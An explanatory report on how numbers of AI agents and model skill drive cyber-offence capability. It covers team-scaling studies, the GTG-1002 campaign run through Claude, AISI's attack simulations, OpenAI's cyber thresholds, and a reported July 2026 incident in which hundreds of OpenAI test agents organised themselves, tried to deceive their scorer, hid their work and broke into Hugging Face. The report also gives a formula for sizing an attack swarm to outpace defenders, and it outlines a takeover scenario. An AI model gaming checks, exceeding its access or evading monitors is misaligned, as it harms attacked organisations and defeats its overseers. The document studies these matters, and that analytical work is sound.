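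The largest gain was 80.8%, for teams with a coordinator on financial analysis. If a single agent solved 30 of 100 such tasks, a team with that gain would solve about 54. Web research improved by 9.2% when agents communicated directly. On planning tasks in a game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. If a single agent solved 30 of 100 of those tasks, a team would solve between 9 and 18.

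These results fit the difference between work that agents can do in parallel and work that must be done in sequence. One agent can study a company's sales while another studies its debts. In the game, each action changes which actions are possible next, so agents have to keep telling one another what has happened, and their summaries leave things out. When the total amount of computing is fixed, each agent also has less of it for its own thinking.

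Adding agents also tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, since there was less left to gain and coordination still added overhead. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues treat this threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

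Training may have since reduced some of these losses. Brown said that earlier models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted them, whereas OpenAI now trains some models together with other agents. Such training can improve how agents communicate, but a step that depends on another must still come after it.

In later experiments, some teams still added nothing. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team and a single agent both completed 73.9% of a set of simulated household tasks, although the team had two to three times as much computing. *Worse Together* (2026) describes agents that each worked for a different user and shared one computing budget. As the groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. A coordinator helped, except in the largest groups. These findings add to the doubts about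 whether copies with different users would act together.

### A hundred agents in three arrangements

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using 100 agents. The agents worked separately, as one team sharing a forum, or as ten separate teams of ten. In each case, an automatic scorer picked the best result. The 12 tasks included speeding up programs, writing formal proofs and exploiting a known flaw in a browser. Each agent had 12 hours. Most experiments used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model.

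Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested one. On all four, the single team scored lower with 100 agents than with 64. Agents on the forum copied successful ideas, which helped a small team but seems to have pulled a large one towards a single approach. The evidence on large teams is thin, with one to five runs for each size, and their forum's index left out some older posts.

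A simple model explains why separate attempts bring less and less. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The expected best of *N* independent attempts is then

*μ* + *a*ₙ · *σ*

where *a*ₙ is the expected highest value in *N* draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For large *N* it is roughly √(2 ln *N*), which grows very slowly:

| Independent attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
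|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

On a task of classifying points in a network, a single agent scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten scored 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The model predicts a best score of 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7 for 100 separate agents and 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1 for ten teams. The teams come out ahead because cooperation raised the average score by more than the separate agents gained from having 100 attempts instead of ten. The teams' measured advantage was 17%, compared with a predicted 13%.

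The table also makes Brown's guess about 1,000 agents plausible, since ten times as many attempts add only 0.6 standard deviations. But a proof either works or doesn't, which changes the calculation. If each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, 1,000 agents succeed about 10% of the time and 10,000 agents about 63%, so the additional 9,000 agents could matter a great deal on a very hard problem.

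Running more agents can also make up for a weaker model. At equal cost, the Qwen teams beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. In one of these, which required putting a difficult theorem into Lean, a single Sol agent beat a single Qwen team, but eight Qwen teams scored 52.0 points while five Sol agents, at the same total cost, scored 47.9. This works only where a reliable test can pick out the best attempt, and attackers often have such a test. Wang and colleagues warn that safety tests of single agents may underestimate what several teams could do.

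### How fast N agents work

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord has summarised such diminishing returns in a single number, which he takes from economics. When *N* people or agents work on one task, their speed compared with that of a single worker is

*S*(*N*) = *N*^λ

Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. At λ = 1, workers never get in one another's way, and twice as many are twice as fast. At λ = 0, extra workers are no help. Ord estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Understanding AI, which gives these speeds:

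| Agents | Speed if λ = 0.5 | Speed if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 |

Using many agents saves time but takes more total work. A thousand agents that finish 32 times as fast as one agent do about 32 times as much work in total. If they finish 126 times as fast, they do about eight times as much.

If the range also holds for OpenAI's newer model, one agent would have needed between one and six years to do what 10,000 did in 88 hours. That is much less than the roughly 100 years the agents worked in total, because much of a swarm's work duplicates other work or goes into coordination. A thousand agents would have needed between 12 and 18 days, which fits Brown's view that OpenAI could have succeeded with fewer.

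One way to estimate λ is to time teams of different sizes on the same task. If ten agents reach a certain score in eight hours and 100 agents reach it in two, ten times as many agents are four times as fast, and λ is log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6. Understanding AI gives Ord's range but not the measurements or method behind it. He notes that the range agrees with economists' estimates for human teams. That agreement makes it plausible but is not separate evidence about machines. The range is wide, and the speedups implied by its two ends differ by a factor of four for 1,000 agents and six for 10,000.

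A single value of λ may also not hold for teams of every size. Under Amdahl's law the speed-up approaches a ceiling, while *N*^λ grows without limit. Wang and colleagues saw scores fall beyond 64 agents, which fits neither formula. λ also depends on the task. It should be close to 1 when agents work on separate targets, and close to 0 when each step has to wait for the previous one. Ord's range is therefore better for rough estimates about one shared project than for predicting what 10,000 agents, let alone 300 million, would achieve.

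### Whether numbers only buy time

Adding agents can do more than save time. A single agent tends to get stuck with its approach instead of trying a team's approaches one after another, while a second agent may try a different one. On the network task, an agent working for 12 hours averaged 52.7, hardly better than the 52.0 it had after six. Two cooperating agents with six hours each raised the average by 5.4 points for the same cost.

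On 17 September 2026, researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, released a paper comparing teams of AI agents with single agents. Understanding AI reports that the teams scored higher on some benchmarks, even though the single agents had plenty of time and computing power, and that only the team completed one of the tasks. Wang and colleagues describe what is probably the same study. Identical agents record verified progress in a shared log, and the study compares a team of up to five with the best of the same number of agents working separately.

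This is the best evidence that adding agents can produce results a single agent would not reach, but it comes from a few tasks and very small teams. "Never" also means only within the time the researchers allowed. A single agent might fail because its memory fills up or because it keeps returning to its first idea. It might help with both problems to have software regularly restart the agent with a summary of its progress and an instruction to try something new. Some of the team's advantage could then disappear, much as GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on puzzle games changed when it could keep its reasoning.

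Measurements so far suggest that a few cooperating agents can sometimes solve problems that one agent does not, and that adding hundreds more mostly saves time. No published test shows 10,000 agents solving a problem that 100 of the same agents could not solve with enough time.

### When time decides

Saving time can still determine the outcome. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, and NPR reports that human mathematicians were closing in on Navier–Stokes. If a single agent had needed several years, people might well have found a proof first.

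A swarm can also speed up experiments on how to train AI, which may make the next model smarter without making the swarm itself smarter. Brown doubts that swarms will make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, but he does not rule out a threefold speedup.

In a conflict, the attacker has to finish before the defender responds. Suppose that a task would take one agent *W* hours and that the defender will stop the attack after *D* hours. The attacker then needs at least

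*N* = (*W*/*D*)^(1/λ)

agents. For example, if breaking into a company and taking control of its systems takes one agent 30 days, and its staff will discover and remove an intruder within 12 hours, the attacker has to work 60 times as fast as one agent. With λ = 0.7 this takes about 350 agents, and with λ = 0.5 it takes 3,600. None of them has to be smarter than the agent that would have needed a month, or than the company's staff. A single agent would fail here even if it could do every step, so in this situation buying time amounts to gaining an ability.

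By the same formula, an attacker needs more agents when defenders respond faster. If the staff respond within one hour instead of 12, the number rises to about 12,000 with λ = 0.7 and more than 500,000 with λ = 0.5. But an attacker can instead spread the agents over many companies, as in the example of the 1,000 banks, and look for one whose staff take a month to notice.

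## The cyberattacks and attack tests of 2025 and 2026

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group of hackers was using its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations at once. Since then, testers have built simulated company networks to find out how much of an attack a model can carry out alone.

Researchers can measure danger most directly in computer intrusion, because an intruder either gets control of a computer or doesn't, and a model can attack a simulated network without harming anyone. They don't need to decide whether the model is smarter than the people who defend such networks.

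### Thirty targets and a handful of intrusions

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic blamed the campaign on a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. During a ten-day investigation, it banned the group's accounts and notified the affected organisations.

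Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, which included exploring the targets' systems, finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting the stolen data by value. At its busiest, it made thousands of requests, several per second. The human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take.

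In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching a database and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. People did about 3% to 5% of the work in these examples, measured by time, so one operator could in principle supervise 20 to 30 intrusions at once. Anthropic's estimate of the human share of the whole effort is much higher, at 10% to 20%. The operators also had to set up each attack and check what Claude told them.

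The checking was necessary because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is smaller when a claim is easy to check. An attacker can test a password in seconds, but may need an expert to tell whether a stolen document is valuable.

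Some security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, that other investigators could use to check the story. It also has a commercial interest in making its model look powerful. The attackers relied mostly on freely available security tools, so it was unclear how much Claude had added to what hackers could already automate.

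Anthropic draws a different conclusion from the use of ordinary tools, arguing that if attackers need only combine existing programs, less experienced groups could soon run similar campaigns. Its evidence that Claude worked independently is mixed. The high rate of requests shows that no person was typing them, but it doesn't show that Claude was making decisions, since the Slammer worm sent thousands of packets per second without making any. Anthropic's description of Claude choosing its next steps based on what it had found would be much better evidence if outsiders could check it. The report includes Claude's mistakes and the low success rate, which makes it less likely to be mere advertising, but its general picture is more trustworthy than its exact percentages.

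### What came from skill and what from numbers

Claude needed skill to respond to what it found in each network, which Slammer could not do. But nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude was a better hacker than the people who normally do this work. Anthropic compares it to a team of experienced hackers and says it could process stolen data more efficiently than any person.

The group's larger advantage was being able to attack more targets with the same staff. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, they can run five to ten times as many operations. A low success rate then matters less, because an attacker with a 5% chance of breaking into any one target has a 79% chance of breaking into at least one of 30, if the attempts are independent.

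The campaign doesn't show how much Claude increased the number of successful intrusions, because nobody knows how many the same group would have managed without it. State-sponsored hackers broke into companies and governments long before they had AI.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

In April 2025, AI systems were still much better at short hacking tasks than at long ones. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes a contest that month in which AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy, one-step challenges, roughly matching the 403 human teams. The humans did far better than the AI teams on the final challenges, which required several steps. These results come from the organiser, Hack The Box, which sells training and tests of this kind.

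The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure how well models can carry out a long attack. The network has about 20 computers, and an attacker needs 32 steps to get from exploring it to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would take 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover getting in from outside.

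AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

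Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. If they were equally good, chance would still produce a gap of this size more than a third of the time. A second simulation, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, gives better evidence of an improvement. The first version got stuck on the office computers and never reached the industrial equipment. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

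A small improvement at each step can make a large difference to a long attack. If a model completes each step with probability *p* and a single failure ends the attempt, it completes all 32 steps with probability *p*³². At 96.3% per step it finishes 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it finishes 60%. This is only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again.

Later in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The test had become too easy to show differences between the best models.

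### What a larger budget buys

Models got further when AISI let them use more tokens, up to a limit of 100 million per attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that an attempt of that length with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. Twenty hours of work by a human expert charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000.

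At such prices an attacker can pay for many attempts. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. In a real network, however, the first failure might alert the defenders. The Last Ones has no defenders and doesn't penalize a model for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

Token budgets also affect the time horizons that AISI measures on shorter tasks. AISI uses a success rate of 80%, whereas METR uses 50%, and it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over several years. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, every time. Without the limit, the models succeed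 so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI had deliberately put weaknesses into The Last Ones. It planted no route for the attacker in its next test, Zero Energy, a better-protected network that it spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

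Two models did succeed. The results, which AISI published on 1 December, appear in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
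| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The "five hours" in the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its typical run took about three times as long.

The models were told only to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. This result fits less well with the idea that speed and numbers can replace skill. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so it differed from the Astra models mainly in skill. But GPT-6.2 Astra's advantage over GPT-6 Astra was that it did the same job in about a third of the time.

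AISI had made a mistake in setting up the network, which let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the models outwitted the NCSC's reviewers. AISI's own review had also missed the mistake.

The test was easier than a real attack in other ways too. Help Net Security reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, one of the usual Windows protections was inactive, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users.

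The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable, because the models might do better with more computing, better software or human help, but it doesn't mean they would do as well against a defended company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thinks the newest models can probably break into some British organisations without help.

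### Thresholds that do not mention intelligence

AI companies use tests like these to decide what precautions a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains its rules for this and covers severe harm, meaning the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two levels that trigger precautions. A model is at "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and at "Critical" if it could create unprecedented new ones.

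In cybersecurity, each level has two alternative conditions:

| Level | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Automates finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice |
| Critical | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develops working attacks on them, without human help | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal |

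Neither level's definition includes general intelligence or a comparison with people. A model reaches the High level mainly by removing bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, so a model no more skilled than human hackers could reach it by letting them attack many more targets. The Critical level requires more originality and independence.

OpenAI's models moved through these levels quickly. Between August and November 2025, their best score in a hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76%, and OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on 1 September, *Path to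 Astra* (2026) placed the model at that level.

Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but this is weak evidence of its ability because it may have memorized some of the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case where Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and then used another published flaw it recalled. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test as well, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

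The most important evidence came from trials in which Astra attacked a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in the browser and combine them into a working attack. That version lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts asked Astra to attack the official one, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours. In each trial, Astra could divide the work among up to 64 agents, so these results show what a team of copies can do.

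Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar improvement but was more cautious about its limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges and never succeeded against a fully protected target. Human ratings of difficulty can also be a poor guide to a model's performance, since Astra solved 39% of the challenges Irregular had labelled hard but only 30% of those labelled medium.

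Astra may not literally meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. The first condition requires success against "many" well-protected systems, but OpenAI's long unassisted trials covered only one browser and one operating system. Zero Energy is closer to the second condition, but AISI published those results three months later, and nobody defended that network. Placing Astra at Critical was still sensible. If OpenAI was wrong, the mistake delayed a product and inconvenienced some customers, whereas the opposite mistake could have given criminals a very dangerous tool.

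A threshold is useful only if reaching it changes what a company does. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the rules, raised particular concerns about the cyber thresholds and argued that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to the Critical level. When Astra approached that level, OpenAI paused some internal work, strengthened its monitoring and at first gave only a small group access to the most advanced cyber functions. It was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that writes the rules for a model it sells could change the next threshold instead of acting on it.

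The levels also measure only what a model can do, not what it tends to do. In one simulation, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests, while Astra, the more capable model, did so in none. Astra may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

### Does a dangerous system have to be general?

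OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in the ability to improve AI itself. A single measure of intelligence would hide these differences. They also fit the argument in Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* that a system very good at biology or hacking could do enormous damage even if it were mediocre at everything else. The article says many people ignore these nearer dangers because they connect catastrophic risk with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost everything humans can. Nobody agrees on what would count as AGI, and it may seem far away.

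The article compares such a system to a toddler with a gun. That makes a slightly different point, because the toddler has no special skill and the danger comes from the weapon someone left within reach. An AI model that is excellent at finding software flaws is more like a brilliant locksmith with poor judgement.

The evidence from computer intrusion only partly supports the argument. Claude and Astra are general-purpose models, and their hacking draws on broad abilities such as programming, reading documentation and noticing when a plan has failed. Their hacking shows that a model can be dangerous before it matches people at everything, but not that a program trained only for hacking would do as well. So far, narrow systems have been more like Slammer, which spread extremely fast but could not change its methods.

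Transformer accepts that one danger, losing control of AI, depends on AGI, but this may concede too much. The systems behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were not AGI by most definitions, yet OpenAI lost control of them for a time. A permanent loss of control would be much harder to bring about, because the systems would have to withstand determined attempts to stop them.

### Planning, attack and defence

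The tests best cover the skills used in an attack, such as finding flaws, breaking into computers and moving through a network. The best models now do all of these well. The tests also cover a good deal of planning, since Zero Energy gave the models a goal and left every step to them. But people always chose the goal, and the typical runs lasted less than two days. The tests don't measure the kind of planning needed for a campaign of several months with changing aims.

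These attacks and tests provide much less evidence about defence. The closest evidence comes from Irregular's tests of evading detection, in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Astra had hardly improved on Sol at this, though it was much better at breaking in. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid its monitors when told to try, but hiding from a monitor for one task is much easier than staying in a network while experts search for the intruder.

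The times from Zero Energy give a rough idea of how fast those experts would need to be. A security team that removed every intruder within five hours would have stopped all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, while one that needed 15.4 hours would have let about half of them succeed. Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody acts on it in time, and many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night.

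GTG-1002 was also vulnerable because its attacks depended on Claude, which ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Anthropic could end the attacks by banning accounts. This defence doesn't work against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Defenders could still remove such a model from their own network, but no company could switch it off everywhere. AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects them to reach the level of the Astra models during 2027.

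## The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on a security test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. This is a better test of the claim than a simulated network, because the target was real and the agents organised the attack themselves.

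Two reports from 26 August give most of the detail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found when OpenAI let them examine its records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

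### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to reach a hidden string of characters, called a flag, which proves that it broke in. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into this way. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

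| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared system, and a message board grows from it |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff trace suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advise that it can continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity brings down the shared system, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes testing and starts to launch tens of thousands of agents |
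| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task starts a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working login credentials for Hugging Face |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Many of the agents suddenly stop running |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems, connects it to the attack and says so publicly |

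Within hours of starting the new board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they spent most of the next two days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped private data there would show how the scoring worked.

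OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check. An agent could have submitted its calculated flag and passed, so the attack didn't improve any agent's score.

Early accounts gave a simpler motive, with Fortune (2026) reporting that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model examine the records of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labelled the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 of them and as finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. The accounts therefore differ less than they seem to. Both also rely on the reasoning that the agents wrote down, which may not include everything that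 influenced them.

### How the agents planned

The agent that started the board had little of its computing budget left when another agent with the same task arrived about ten hours later. It sent the newcomer a file of its findings. The newcomer, which had a much larger budget, then gave out hundreds of assignments, and many of the agents that received them passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

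During the attack, agents specialised in different parts of the job, and several coordinators told others which part to take. The agents also developed rules for working together, under which an agent could claim a task, ask others to hold off, or veto a risky step. When the list of messages grew too long, agents set up personal inboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them.

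Some agents gave up their own task for the group. Coordinators had recruiters look for agents that were nearly out of budget and persuade them to try experiments that could end their run. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself.

These sacrifices were often smaller than they appear. Many of the volunteers had already seen their calculated flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it, so they thought they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one of the riskiest kinds of experiment decided not to run it on itself because it estimated the risk to its own score at more than 10%. But many agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own task, and the investigators saw no sign that agents were leaving the common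 work to others.

The agents were much better at organising work than at choosing what to work on. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist. They had several theories about when their computers would restart, but their predictions from these theories failed. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Many joined the attack on Hugging Face without a clear idea of how it would help them. A group of competent human hackers might have asked sooner whether the project made sense, although people in large organisations also spend months on projects that nobody has questioned.

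Still, the campaign lasted longer than the typical runs in the simulated networks, and no person set its intermediate goals. The agents lacked the lasting memory that a human organisation has, but they left notes and tools that let other agents continue their work after they stopped running.

### What they reached, and how it ended

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one, according to the technical report that OpenAI published with its summary. They also gained administrator access to a cluster of computers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. To do this, they found and used flaws that nobody had reported.

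Neither company has reported that the agents destroyed anything. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, which millions of people could have downloaded. The agents had enough access to do far more damage. One noticed that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's servers and decided not to.

Agents also tried to hide some of their work, mainly from the scorer they imagined, but they did little to keep what they had taken. At about 01:30 Universal Time on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents shut them down. The attack had already lost most of its momentum when Hugging Face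 cut off access the next day. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked and waited or told the others.

The attack is weak evidence about how well a group of AI agents could resist determined opponents, because OpenAI was not trying to stop it. OpenAI didn't find out that its agents were behind the attack until 20 July. In the meantime, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face's response is more encouraging. The company says it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, and it shut the intruders out within about two days of the first break-in.

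The return of the message board is more worrying. OpenAI erased the first one on 6 July, and by 8 July agents had built another. They could do this without planning it or remembering the old board, because OpenAI had trained the main model while agents were already using such boards, and new copies of it looked for help in much the same way. Removing individual agents or their messages leaves that habit in the model's weights.

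### What number added

Having more agents made it more likely that one would try contacting the others. Once one did, the rest didn't need to come up with the idea themselves. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. The idea was probably not very rare, because agents started several boards independently.

The break-in combined the discoveries of several agents. The agent that started the board suggested looking for credentials. Another found some the next day, and early on 11 July it found a way to read data from one of Hugging Face's servers. A third agent repeated this and explained it to the others. Hundreds then joined in, and about 11 hours after the first break-in a fourth agent ran its own commands on a server. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

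A single strong agent might have reached many of these results, because individual agents made the decisive discoveries. One agent found both the credentials and the first way in, and OpenAI says the method for calculating the flags was easy to work out from public code. The simulated attacks also suggest that one agent with enough time could do much of what this group did. But it would probably have taken longer, and it could not have worked on dozens of servers at once.

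Some experiments, however, were impossible for a lone agent. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so the agent could never use what its own submission revealed. But it could use the board to get the result to the others after it had stopped, which is how the group learned part of the command that started the scorer. In the tests of large teams on shared problems, having more agents mostly saved time, but here it also let the group learn things that a lone agent could not.

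Wijk and colleagues list several results that they think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved, even if it ran for a very long time. These include modified versions of the test programs and tools for altering the records of what an agent had done. But they warn that they ran no experiments to test how hard these results were to achieve. They also find it difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

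The board may even have made the agents less successful. The first agent on the board told its successor that the scorer was strict, and this false claim spread along with the useful discoveries. Without the board, some agents might have submitted their calculated flags and passed. Having more agents and better communication helped the group do harm but did not help it reach its goal.

### A capable model as well as a large group

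About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the research model as highly capable and similar in scale to Sol, though training can make one model much better than another of the same size. OpenAI also calls the research model highly persistent, and the agents that drove the attack used an unusually large amount of reasoning.

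We can't tell from this case how much the agents' numbers mattered and how much their intelligence did. A thousand copies of a weak model might have filled the message board with useless suggestions. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same tasks without any communication, and then give a weaker model a message board. Neither report describes such a comparison. Training for cooperation is a third possible explanation. OpenAI had trained some of its models to work in teams, and it believes this led agents to seek each other out even where it had not allowed this.

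The attack is better evidence that an AI system can be dangerous without being smarter than humans, a claim that doesn't require numbers to make up for a lack of skill. The hundreds of agents were clearly skilled at computer intrusion, since they found previously unknown flaws in a real company's systems. But they also misunderstood their own test, believed weak theories and got in one another's way. Nothing in their behaviour suggests that they were better than people at reasoning in general.

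### Was it halfway to a takeover?

Cotra considers the attack far more serious than earlier cases in which AI models cheated on tests. According to Mother Jones, she wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cases of six months before. The earlier cases mostly involved one agent that changed a test or looked up an answer. In this attack, a large group of agents pursued a forbidden goal for days and tried to hide what they had done.

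Cotra imagines a takeover that begins inside an AI company. Agents would keep a hidden group of copies running, draw newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group would gradually gain control. Cotra doesn't claim that the July agents were trying to do this. She worries that another change as large as the last one might lead agents to try, and that people may not get another clear warning first.

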